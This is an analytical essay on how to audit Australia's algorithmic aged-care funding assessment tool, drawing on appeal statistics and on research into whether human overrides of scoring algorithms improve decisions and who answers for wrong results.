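Suppose 2% of applicants seek a review and reviewers change 59% of those decisions. Reviewers have then found about 1.2% of all results to be wrong (0.02 × 0.59 = 0.0118) and about 0.8% to be right. Nobody has checked the other 98%, so on these figures alone the true error rate could be anything from 1.2% to 99.2%. The range is even wider in Australia, where fewer than one assessment in 200 led to a review request.

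Unreviewed results probably don't resemble reviewed ones. People with an obvious mistake in their assessment have more reason to ask for a review, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. But some families told HelloCare (2026) that they were reluctant to seek a review in case the person's level went down, which has the opposite effect. People who receive too much have no reason to complain, so reviews will miss nearly all over-assessments. The federal Crossbench (2026), MPs from outside the government and the main opposition, wrote to the aged care minister in February that the IAT was "vastly over-assessing" some people and under-assessing others.

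The outcomes are also ambiguous. Internal reviewers must use the same score bands as the delegate, so most model errors appear in the statistics as correct decisions. A changed decision doesn't necessarily mean the assessor made a mistake, because the applicant may have sent new medical evidence. Some requests may have been about priority or another service rather than the funding level.

Idaho had a similar gap. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, while officials thought that at most 15% of all budgets were too low.

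### What Medicare Advantage appeals show

Medicare Advantage has far more data. In 2024 insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, while nobody appealed about 3.6 million refusals.

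The overturn rate was even higher for admission to skilled nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the Office of Inspector General at the federal health department (HHS), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column below is the share appealed multiplied by the share overturned.

| Refusals | Appealed | Appeals overturned | Refusals overturned on appeal |
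|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2019 | 7.5% | over 80% | about 6% |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, a few services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

An overturn rate of 95% is alarming whatever the explanation, because almost everyone who appealed had to wait for care that the insurer then agreed to cover. But it doesn't mean that 95% of all refusals were wrong, since doctors choose which ones to appeal, and KFF notes that a successful appeal may simply supply a document missing from the original request. A missing document would still be a failure of the process, but a better form might fix it.

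The rate also depends on how the insurer handles appeals. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may refuse more carelessly, or Kaiser may be more reluctant to admit mistakes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and individual marketplace plans have no such automatic review, and they overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. If so, a stronger appeal system raises the rate even when the original decisions are no worse.

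In the same data, the Medicare Advantage rate was 67%, compared with 80.7% for 2024. The difference may not reflect an improvement, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, weighted by how many members each has. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages, so readers can't put the two years on the same basis.

naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's data, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that patients appealed. That rate may not measure the accuracy of the prediction tool, nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using it for admission decisions a year before. If that is true, the 97% reflects the decisions of naviHealth's reviewers.

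### An audit of the refusals themselves

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had already used a better method, sampling refusals at random whether or not anyone had appealed. Staff drew the sample from every refusal that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It included 247 usable refusals of prior authorisation.

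Experts in Medicare's rules checked each file. If the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the records. If that doctor wanted a second opinion or thought the patient needed the service, three doctors discussed the case until they agreed. The office estimated that 13% of the refusals were for requests that met Medicare's rules. At that rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in the year.

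The 13% of refusals that were wrong is about twice the share of all refusals that insurers overturned on appeal in 2019, but less than a sixth of the share of appeals that succeeded. Either appeal figure would therefore have been a badly wrong estimate of how often insurers made mistakes. Only 3% of refusals were wrong and reversed within three months, so roughly three in four of the wrong ones remained uncorrected.

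Because the reviewers read the files, they could also see why requests had failed. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its criteria allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Staff had applied the rule correctly, but it was stricter than Medicare's, so this resembles a model error. Another insurer refused an injection because it said records were missing when they were already in the file, which is closer to an input error.

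The office audited refusals to pay bills in the same way and found a coding mistake in which an insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and treated it as out of network. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A patient or provider appealing a single $108 bill would probably not have discovered that other claims might be affected.

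The audit covered 247 cases, so its 13% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the office deliberately took fewer cases from the insurers with the most refusals. The method also made agreement with the insurer more likely. When the first doctor thought a service unnecessary, the office could accept the refusal without a panel, so that doctor's mistake could go uncorrected. The reviewers couldn't find a need that nobody had written down. They also didn't sample approvals, so the audit can't show how often insurers paid for care that patients didn't need. The audit predates the 2024 rules that restricted insurers' own criteria.

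Germany routinely checks care assessments. *Qualitätsbericht über die Ergebnisse der internen und übergreifenden Qualitätsprüfungen der Medizinischen Dienste* (Klose, Fleer and Kowalski, 2026) covers the checks for 2025, which the assessment services carried out both internally and across services. Such checks can examine cases in which nobody objected. This matters because objections to care grades are as one-sided as Australian reviews, since someone placed one grade too high is unlikely to object. Of the people assessed for the first time, 21.3% received no grade, 29% received grade 1 and only 0.9% received grade 5, the highest (Medizinischer Dienst Bund, 2026), so about 99% could hope for a higher grade.

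### When is a lower result wrong?

A funding cut may be correct. At the Senate hearing, a senior official, Greg Pugh, argued that assessors' discretion under the old home care programme had given some people more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds. He said assessors had approved 20–25% of packages at the top level in 2024–25, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. A gap that large is hard to explain by differences in health alone. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may be unable to find a worker or may be saving for an emergency.

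An auditor therefore can't use someone's previous budget as the measure of what they should get now. A man who falls from level 4 to level 3 after recovering from a stroke may be correctly placed. A woman who rises from level 3 to level 4 but needs level 5 is underfunded, and an audit that looked only at cuts would miss her.

Level 5 can be Joan's lawful funding level and still not pay for the help she needs. An auditor who checks results only against the score bands will find input errors and coding mistakes but will miss badly placed thresholds, because the auditor is using those thresholds as the standard.

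A government may also choose to fund only part of what people need. If every professional in an audit thinks every funding level is 10% too low, the tool may be ranking people correctly and the shortfall may come from the budget. The auditor should report this shortfall separately from mistakes about individuals.

### How to audit a tool like the IAT

In June 2026 Senator Pocock complained at an estimates hearing that no independent clinicians had verified the IAT's outcomes, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The Ombudsman's investigation didn't provide that check, and the possible audit outlined by ANAO, the national auditor, would examine how the department implemented and delivered the assessment system. The remaining option is the independent review due in 2027, which could check the outcomes if the government gives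 it access to applicants.

The auditor should first choose people at random from everyone who had an assessment, including those found ineligible and those who seem happy with the result. Two professionals should then assess each person separately. Neither should know the original level or the other's opinion, because a professional who has seen "level 5" on the file will tend to choose a level near it. They should visit soon after the original assessment. If they visit someone with motor neurone disease two months later, a higher score may reflect real decline rather than an error.

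Each professional has two jobs: to complete the IAT questionnaire again, and to decide independently how much help the person needs. The auditor can then run the corrected answers through the algorithm and compare three levels. These examples are invented:

| Original level | Level from corrected answers | Level the professionals chose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No error |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Input error |
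| 5 | 5 | 6 | Model error |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Both, in the same direction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Both, cancelling out |

The last row shows why an auditor needs to collect all three. An auditor who compared only the original level with the professionals' choice would call that case correct. If the department then trained assessors to answer more accurately, the person would drop to level 4.

Some of the data on input errors may already exist. Since 29 June 2026, delegates who return an assessment for correction have been able to see both the original and the revised outcome, according to training materials reported in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. If the department keeps both outcomes, it can count how often a correction changes the level. That count could miss some errors, because delegates mostly work from the file, where an untrue answer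 can still be complete and consistent.

An auditor doesn't need to sample cases to find coding mistakes. A second team could write its own version of the algorithm from the published rules, run a full year of assessments through both versions and look at every case where the levels differ.

The auditor also has to count errors in both directions. If 80 out of 1,000 people are one level too low and 60 are one level too high, the average level is almost right and the department's total spending may be close to what it should be, but 140 people have the wrong budget. The size of each error also matters, because a one-level mistake involves the most money at the top of the scale.

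People will have to agree to take part, and fear of being downgraded could bias the sample. Those who suspect that their funding level is too high have good reason to refuse a second visit. The department could promise that nobody will lose funding because of what the auditors find, and that it will raise levels that are too low. Without the promise that nobody will lose funding, the audit would probably undercount overpayments.

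### How many people would it take?

Suppose the auditor expects about 10% of results to be wrong and wants an estimate within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a random sample is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. Here that gives

3.8416 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 864.4

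so the auditor needs about 865 completed cases. If a third of people decline, that means approaching about 1,300. The size of the programme hardly matters, and 865 would do almost equally well for 50,000 assessments or 500,000. Precision is expensive, though. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 cases.

Officials told the Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Even if every assessment took that long, having two professionals assess each of 865 people would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs for a year, not counting travel and analysis. The 1,730 visits would be about a third of one per cent of the assessments Australia completes each year, and their cost would be small compared with the A$1.5 billion in assessment contracts.

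A sample of 865 can give a good estimate of the national error rate but a poor one for the groups critics worry about most. If one applicant in 200 has a particular disease, the sample will include only four or five people with it. The auditor should take extra cases from groups where there is reason to expect errors, then weight the results so that these groups don't distort the overall rate. With 200 people in a group and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem.

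An Australian audit should report separate results for people with motor neurone disease. Liao reported that in June the government created a separate priority pathway for them after the IAT repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. The audit should also report separately on First Nations applicants and people assessed by phone. Officials said about 24% of IAT assessments took place by phone, so a sample of 865 would include roughly 208 of them. With so few, chance could easily hide a difference between error rates of 15% by phone and 10% in person.

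Nursing home residents in Medicare Advantage need the same attention. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers refused 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Perhaps many residents could get enough care where they were, or perhaps reviewers assumed so without reading the file. An auditor can't tell which from the refusal rates, but could find out by reading a few hundred randomly chosen files.

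### What if the professionals disagree?

The hardest part of an audit is deciding what the right answer was. Open Forum points out that experts can disagree even when they use well-developed tools. If two nurses visit Joan and one chooses level 5 and the other level 6, the auditor can't conclude from the second nurse's choice alone that the algorithm's level 5 was wrong.

The audit needs two professionals to assess each person because their rate of disagreement is the benchmark for the tool. Suppose they choose different levels for 30% of people, and the tool differs from each of them about 32% of the time. The tool is then about as close to a professional as another professional would be, and it would be misleading to report that it gets a third of cases wrong. If it differed from them 50% of the time, it would be adding errors of its own. The auditor should also check the direction of the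 disagreements. When two professionals disagree, each will choose the higher level about half the time, so a tool that chooses the lower level in nine out of ten disagreements is biased, even if its total number of disagreements looks normal.

For individual cases, a cautious rule is to call a result wrong only when it falls outside the range of the two professionals' opinions. A level 5 is too low if they independently choose 6 and 7, but defensible if they choose 5 and 6. This rule will miss some real errors, so the auditor could send borderline cases to a third professional, or to a panel like the inspector general's. A confident panel member can persuade the others, but recording each opinion before the discussion would at least show how often that might have happened.

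Professionals will agree more if the auditor asks clear questions, such as what help Joan needs in an ordinary week, how long each task takes and which tasks her daughter will reliably do. Asking what level of funding she should have invites them to guess at prices. With a list of tasks and times, the auditor can work out the cost at local prices and see which budget covers it. The list also shows why professionals disagree. If one nurse allows 20 minutes for a shower and another allows 45, they can discuss that difference.

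Even a careful list depends on a view of how much support is enough. One professional may plan for Joan to be clean, fed and safe, while another may plan for her to get to church on Sundays. The auditor can't settle this disagreement by taking more samples. Parliament or the department has to state the standard, preferably before the audit begins, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

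Later events can help an auditor check a funding decision, but they aren't enough by themselves. If people at level 5 go into hospital after falls far more often than people with similar health at level 6, level 5 funding may be too low. But Joan might stay out of hospital because her daughter postponed her move and provided her care unpaid, and Joan's budget would then look sufficient in the outcome data.

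## Do professionals' overrides make decisions more accurate?

Assessors' overrides can make a tool's results less accurate as well as more accurate. No study seems to have checked overrides of home care funding against an independent measure of need. The best evidence comes from fields such as bail, where later events show whether the professional or the tool was right. A few studies look at benefit schemes, which are closer to care funding, but they report what assessors did without testing whether it was right.

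### Formulas against clinical judgement

The case against overrides goes back to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. Grove and Meehl later described the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A clinician considers the facts about a person, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement, while the mechanical method applies an equation or fixed rule to the facts. In 136 studies, the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. Clinicians did better in at most 5% of them, according to a preface by Meehl quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

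*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were modestly more accurate on average, by about 10%. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and the two methods were about equal in roughly half the studies or more. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a small advantage for statistical methods. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs less and gives the same result for the same answers.

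These comparisons mainly test how well facts are combined, but assessors often want to override a tool because it lacks a relevant fact. Meehl himself described a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. If Joan's nurse thinks the IAT gives too little weight to incontinence, she is reweighing answers already on the form, which people tend to do worse than formulas. But if she saw something that no question covers, the research gives her less reason to defer to the tool.

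The studies also had outcomes to check predictions against. Nothing that happens to Joan next year will prove that she needed level 6.

### Judges who overrode risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) provides the strongest direct evidence against overrides. The researchers studied bail judges in a large US city, who decide which defendants can go home before trial. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention, but judges could override the recommendation. The law allowed judges to consider only those two risks, so the researchers measured accuracy by how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

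A lenient judge will usually see more of this misconduct than a strict one, even if she predicts equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, a rate of 15%, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

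The tool would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved from the misconduct rates among defendants released by more lenient judges.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of the tool raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the rest, for defendants with similar observable characteristics, and had similar years of experience. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the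 less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Good and bad overriders had similar override rates, which is the most useful finding for care funding. An agency that only counts overrides, as Australia's department planned to do, can't tell which assessors are improving decisions.

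The 90% figure cannot be applied to the IAT. The city had tested its tool against what defendants later did, but nobody has shown that the IAT's levels match what people need. Angelova and colleagues also warn that their method is hard to use where decision-makers may pursue several aims at once. A care budget is meant to keep someone safe, clean, mobile and in touch with other people, so there is no single rate to compare.

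Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse staff, and that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

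### Child welfare staff and a faulty score

The best evidence that overrides can make decisions more accurate comes from a fault in software used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model used county records to estimate the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again, and staff saw a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

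For a time, the software wrongly read some records as zeros, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those where the law required an investigation.

Staff investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low, as the results for displayed scores from 11 to 15 show:

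| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | Over 50% |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the tool counted no earlier reports, a worker could open the file and find several. The staff had also made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

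The result is encouraging, but the study measured accuracy mainly against the corrected score. It therefore shows that staff often noticed when the tool had the wrong data, but doesn't show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score. The figures for services come closer to measuring real need, but they depend on a social worker's judgement and exist only for families the county investigated.

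This fits the bail study, where the tool was working as intended and most overrides made things worse. Together, the two studies suggest that overrides help most when a professional has information that the tool has lost or never had. An assessor who has spent two hours in someone's home is more likely to have such information than a delegate who sees only the questionnaire. But Allegheny's staff were essentially correcting input errors, and Australian delegates can already return a questionnaire that contains them. Neither study tested whether professionals can recognise a badly placed threshold.

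### Dutch assessors who can strike out jobs

Dutch disability insurance is closer to a funding decision. It pays people for lost earning capacity, using this formula:

degree of disability = (1 − possible earnings now ÷ previous earnings) × 100

A doctor records what the applicant can do, and an algorithm searches a database for jobs that match. An occupational assessor then reviews the list and can remove unsuitable jobs, because the algorithm can't take account of mental capacity or social skills. Removing a well-paid job lowers the applicant's possible earnings and can raise their benefit.

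Suppose a woman used to earn €3,000 a month and, based on the listed jobs, could now earn an estimated €2,000. Her degree of disability is 33.3%, and she gets nothing because the minimum is 35%. The assessor strikes out a job that would involve calming angry customers, and the estimate falls to €1,900. Her degree of disability is now 36.7%, so she receives 28% of her old earnings, or €840 a month.

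Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, studied applications from 2006 to mid-2017. Average previous wages dropped suddenly just above the benefit thresholds, which suggests that assessors were moving lower-paid applicants over them. Records of which jobs assessors struck out also suggest this. About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with another. The researchers predicted that 13% of rejected applicants in the highest-paid third would get benefits if randomly reassigned to another assessor. Almost none in the lowest-paid third would, apparently because assessors had already done what they could for them.

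The study doesn't establish whether the overrides were right. Under the formula, a low-paid worker must be more severely disabled than a high-paid one to reach the same percentage, and assessors may have thought this unfair and compensated for it. They may also have known that some of the listed jobs were unrealistic. Without an independent measure of disability, we can't distinguish favouritism from good judgement. The study does show that assessors still differ when they apply a detailed formula with limited discretion, so a government should expect similar differences if it lets assessors override the IAT.

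### Why staff may rarely override

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring tool at its job centres that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. About a third of them fell into the lowest profile and in practice got almost no help. Counsellors could change the profile, and 49.3% did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

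Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. Each counsellor had an average of 234 clients, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes. A five-minute justification would have nearly doubled the time spent on a case. Staff also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

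Polish staff did not think the tool was nearly always right, even though they rarely overrode it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. The government decided to scrap the tool after the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that an act of parliament should have set out the data it used.

Automation bias may explain some of the low rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Earlier research found that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on software, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. But much of this research was on aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a correct answer. People forecasting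 behaviour often show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Recent work puts more emphasis on working conditions. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how staff oversaw it, as did the mental shortcuts that earlier research had concentrated on. An agency that trained its staff about automation bias but kept the five-minute interviews would probably see little change.

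A recommendation can also influence people who learn nothing new from it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even when the risk prediction stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges are partly protected from blame if they follow a recommendation and things go wrong, and have more to explain if they reject it.

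Public pressure doesn't reliably make overrides more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### When assessors change the answers instead

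An assessor who can't change a result, or finds it too much trouble, can still change the information entered into the tool. Researchers can look for signs of this in the scores near a threshold. If assessors record what they find, about as many people should score just below the threshold as just above it. Unusually few scores just below it and unusually many just above it suggest that assessors have been changing what they record to get people over the threshold.

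Hernández-Pizarro, Nicodemo and López Casasnovas (2020), in *Discontinuous System of Allowances*, found this pattern in long-term care assessments in Catalonia, Spain. Assessors rated 47 everyday tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score determined one of six levels of benefit. The researchers estimated that assessors had raised almost 9,000 people, about 3% of claimants, over a threshold between 2008 and 2011. This cost around €838,000 a month.

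The assessors had little to gain, since they earned a fixed wage, met each claimant only once and didn't tell claimants their scores. The most persuasive evidence came from a 2012 reform that cut the six levels to three. By 2014 the spikes at the abolished thresholds had disappeared and the spikes at the remaining thresholds had grown, which a change in people's health could not explain.

In Japan, assessors seem to have been protecting people from cuts. *Causes and Consequences of Manipulation of Social Insurance Benefits* (Ishihara and Takahashi, 2022) found that scores on repeat assessments in a city near Tokyo clustered just above the line for keeping the current benefit level, but not at the line for a higher one. First assessments showed little sign of this pattern. The researchers estimated that the clustering raised monthly care spending by 5.7%. It was no more common among assessors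 who worked for care providers, so profit was probably not the main reason.

Money does affect assessments in some systems. Roy's *Strategic Coding in the Assessment of Long-Term Care Needs* found that French nursing homes, which are paid more for more disabled residents, rated people as more disabled than community assessors did. In England, some social workers admitted they would exaggerate, and 34% of the 300 surveyed for Community Care's *Social workers consider ‘bending’ rules for clients* (2007) said they would bend the rules to help a client qualify. Research covered in Community Care's *Social workers ‘more generous’ to clients in high-threshold councils* (2012) suggested that councils that raised their eligibility threshold might save less than they expected because of this.

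Falsifying answers is a poor substitute for an override. Taking one point off Joan's functional score would overshoot level 6, so her nurse would have to falsify other answers too, for instance by recording more help than Joan receives.

When assessors change a score to get someone more funding, they also distort the data, which can make a bad threshold look justified. Suppose 1,000 people who really score 24 need an average of 20 hours of help a week, and 1,000 who really score 25 need 19. Assessors record a 24 for the 300 people in the second group with the greatest needs, who average 22 hours. The recorded averages are then about 20.5 hours at 24 and 17.7 at 25. The real difference of one hour looks like almost three, so an analyst would see more reason to keep a large jump in funding between the two scores.

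There is no published evidence on whether IAT assessors do this, but the conditions for it exist. One point can be worth A$38,400 a year, far more than the roughly €1,000 that each adjusted claimant gained in Catalonia. In June 2026 the department began giving assessors more information about how their answers affect the level, The Medical Republic reported. This helps them find honest mistakes, but it also shows them which answers to change. The department could check for shading by comparing the numbers of people who score 24 and 25 before and after that date.

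Allowing overrides might reduce shading but probably wouldn't end it. In Virginia, officers who prepare risk scores for bail hearings can override the recommendation if they give written reasons. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports that many still influenced the tool's inputs or results informally. It can be hard to tell shading from interpretation. One question counted people as employed if they worked 20 hours a week. An officer included work that defendants hadn't declared for tax, because he thought the question was really about how they spent their time. Polish counsellors faced a similar problem because their form had no option for homelessness. Some picked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", and others made sure the person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score.

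Hernández-Pizarro and colleagues propose removing the thresholds instead, so that each point adds only about €8 a month in Catalonia. Assessors would then gain little for a client by changing one answer. They might still raise everyone's score slightly, so the researchers would also fix the total budget.

### Can a right to override excuse a poor tool?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies create "a false sense of security" and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Poland's ministry could say that counsellors made the final decision, although they changed only about one profile in 170.

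Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it, and would give the public a chance to review both. For the IAT, the department would have to test whether assessors' overrides improved funding decisions before relying on them as a safeguard.

One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad. Allegheny's staff caught many faulty scores, and they had time to look at the records and a source of information separate from the tool. Oversight may fail in many agencies because staff there lack those conditions. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard but criticises the lack of attention to its quality in European law. Under European data protection guidelines, oversight must already be "meaningful, rather than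 just a token gesture", though *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has fully defined what that means.

Another reply is that testing a tool in advance won't reveal every case it handles badly. Someone with a rare combination of needs may apply after the launch, and she can't wait for the next version. Green's argument is a reason not to treat overrides as proof that a tool is safe, but it doesn't follow that nobody should be able to override the tool in her case.

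His argument therefore gives little support to Australia's ban, because the department took away the assessors' power without first introducing stronger institutional checks.

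## Who answers for a wrong result?

Taking away an assessor's power to change a result leaves open who has to answer for it. Answering can mean explaining the result, correcting it, compensating the person or facing discipline, and these duties can fall on different people. Joan's nurse may have to explain her level 5 result to her, though only the minister can change the score bands that produced it.

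### Explaining, correcting, compensating and disciplining

Correcting a wrong result doesn't make up for the care a person missed before the correction. Arkansas stopped Ginger Elder's home care in 2019 and later restored about 30 hours a week. She and two other plaintiffs argued in *Elder v. Putnam* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) that the restored hours did not compensate her for the care and medical treatment she had gone without.

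People who had no say in a result may also have to explain it. In June 2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing updated its manual for assessment organisations with a note on explaining IAT outcomes to older people. An assessor can explain the answers she recorded, but she could hardly have explained the equations behind the compounding factors, because the department didn't release details of the algorithm until October.

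The table shows how each candidate might answer for a wrong result. The clinical reviewer and the insurer are from Medicare Advantage, and most of the others are from Australian aged care.

| Candidate | Can explain | Can correct | Can compensate | Who can discipline or sanction them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The answers | Wrong answers, while the form is open | Rarely | Employer, professional board |
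| Delegate | The legal basis | Wrong answers, by returning the form | Rarely | Employer |
| Clinical reviewer | The clinical grounds for refusing | Any refusal they review | Rarely | Employer, licensing board |
| Agency | How the tool works | Wrong answers on review, and the tool itself | Yes, if the law allows | Courts, and Parliament through the minister |
| Minister | Why the rules are as they are | The rules | Through the budget | Parliament, voters |
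| Insurer | Its criteria and process | Any refusal | Yes, if a court orders it or the case settles | Regulator |
| Tool designer | Weights, data and code | The tool, if the customer agrees | Mainly under its contract | Customer |

Clinicians have the most to lose personally, because a professional board can stop them from working. Most of the people who can correct a model error are further down the table, and few of them will meet the applicant.

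Compensation is the weakest of the four in Australian aged care. Federal agencies can pay people for losses caused by defective administration, but they decide case by case whether to do so. Defective administration can include an unreasonable failure to set up proper procedures. The Ombudsman's finding that the department ran the assessment system unreasonably might therefore support a claim, but the department could answer that the law required the level it gave.

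### A good day under four rules

Arthur, an invented applicant, is 79 and has dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which alertness and thinking can change greatly from day to day. On the morning the nurse visits, he washes, dresses and makes her tea. His wife says that four days out of seven he can't do any of this safely. The nurse scores what she sees, which gives 30 for functional independence and 28 for needs met, with significant compounding factors. That puts Arthur at level 3, worth about A$22,000 a year. She thinks he needs level 5, at about A$39,700.

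It isn't obvious what an accurate answer would be. On a bad day Arthur would score 24 for function and, if nothing else changed, be at level 7. His average over the week is

(4 × 24 + 3 × 30) ÷ 7 ≈ 26.6

which rounds to 27 and gives level 4. No functional score gives level 5 while his needs met score stays at 28.

| Rule | Who could have changed the result | What might have stopped them | Who would probably get the blame |
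|---|---|---|---|
| No override | The nurse, by changing her answers before she finalised them or after the delegate returned them | No functional score gives level 5 | The nurse, for scoring a good day |
| Escalation | A central reviewer, if the nurse referred the case | The nurse's workload, or a strict test for exceptions | The nurse if she didn't refer it, otherwise the reviewer |
| Free override | The nurse | Paperwork, or doubts about the wife's account | The nurse |
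| Compulsory sign-off | A clinical reviewer | A complete file describing a good day | The reviewer who signed |

Under the ban, the nurse's scoring would be the only act of judgement an investigator could find when looking for a mistake. She would deserve some of the blame, because Arthur's wife described the bad days and the nurse could have asked more questions or visited again. If the weekly average was the right way to score him, the nurse's mistake cost him one level, or about A$7,700 a year. The rule, which she could do nothing about, cost him the other level, or about A$10,000.

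Escalation divides the responsibility more sensibly, because the nurse has to report what she knows and the reviewer has to act on it. It fails if she doesn't realise the morning was unusual, or if she does but has learned that reviewers turn nearly everyone down. In the second case, the agency should answer for discouraging her.

Blaming the nurse is fairest when she can override the tool freely, because she has both the information and the power to correct the result. But free overrides can also hide a fault in the tool. Suppose the tool underfunds 1,000 people with fluctuating dementia and nurses correct 600 of the results. The other 400 will look like separate mistakes by nurses. Only the agency can see that all 1,000 people have the same disease, so it should still answer for the pattern.

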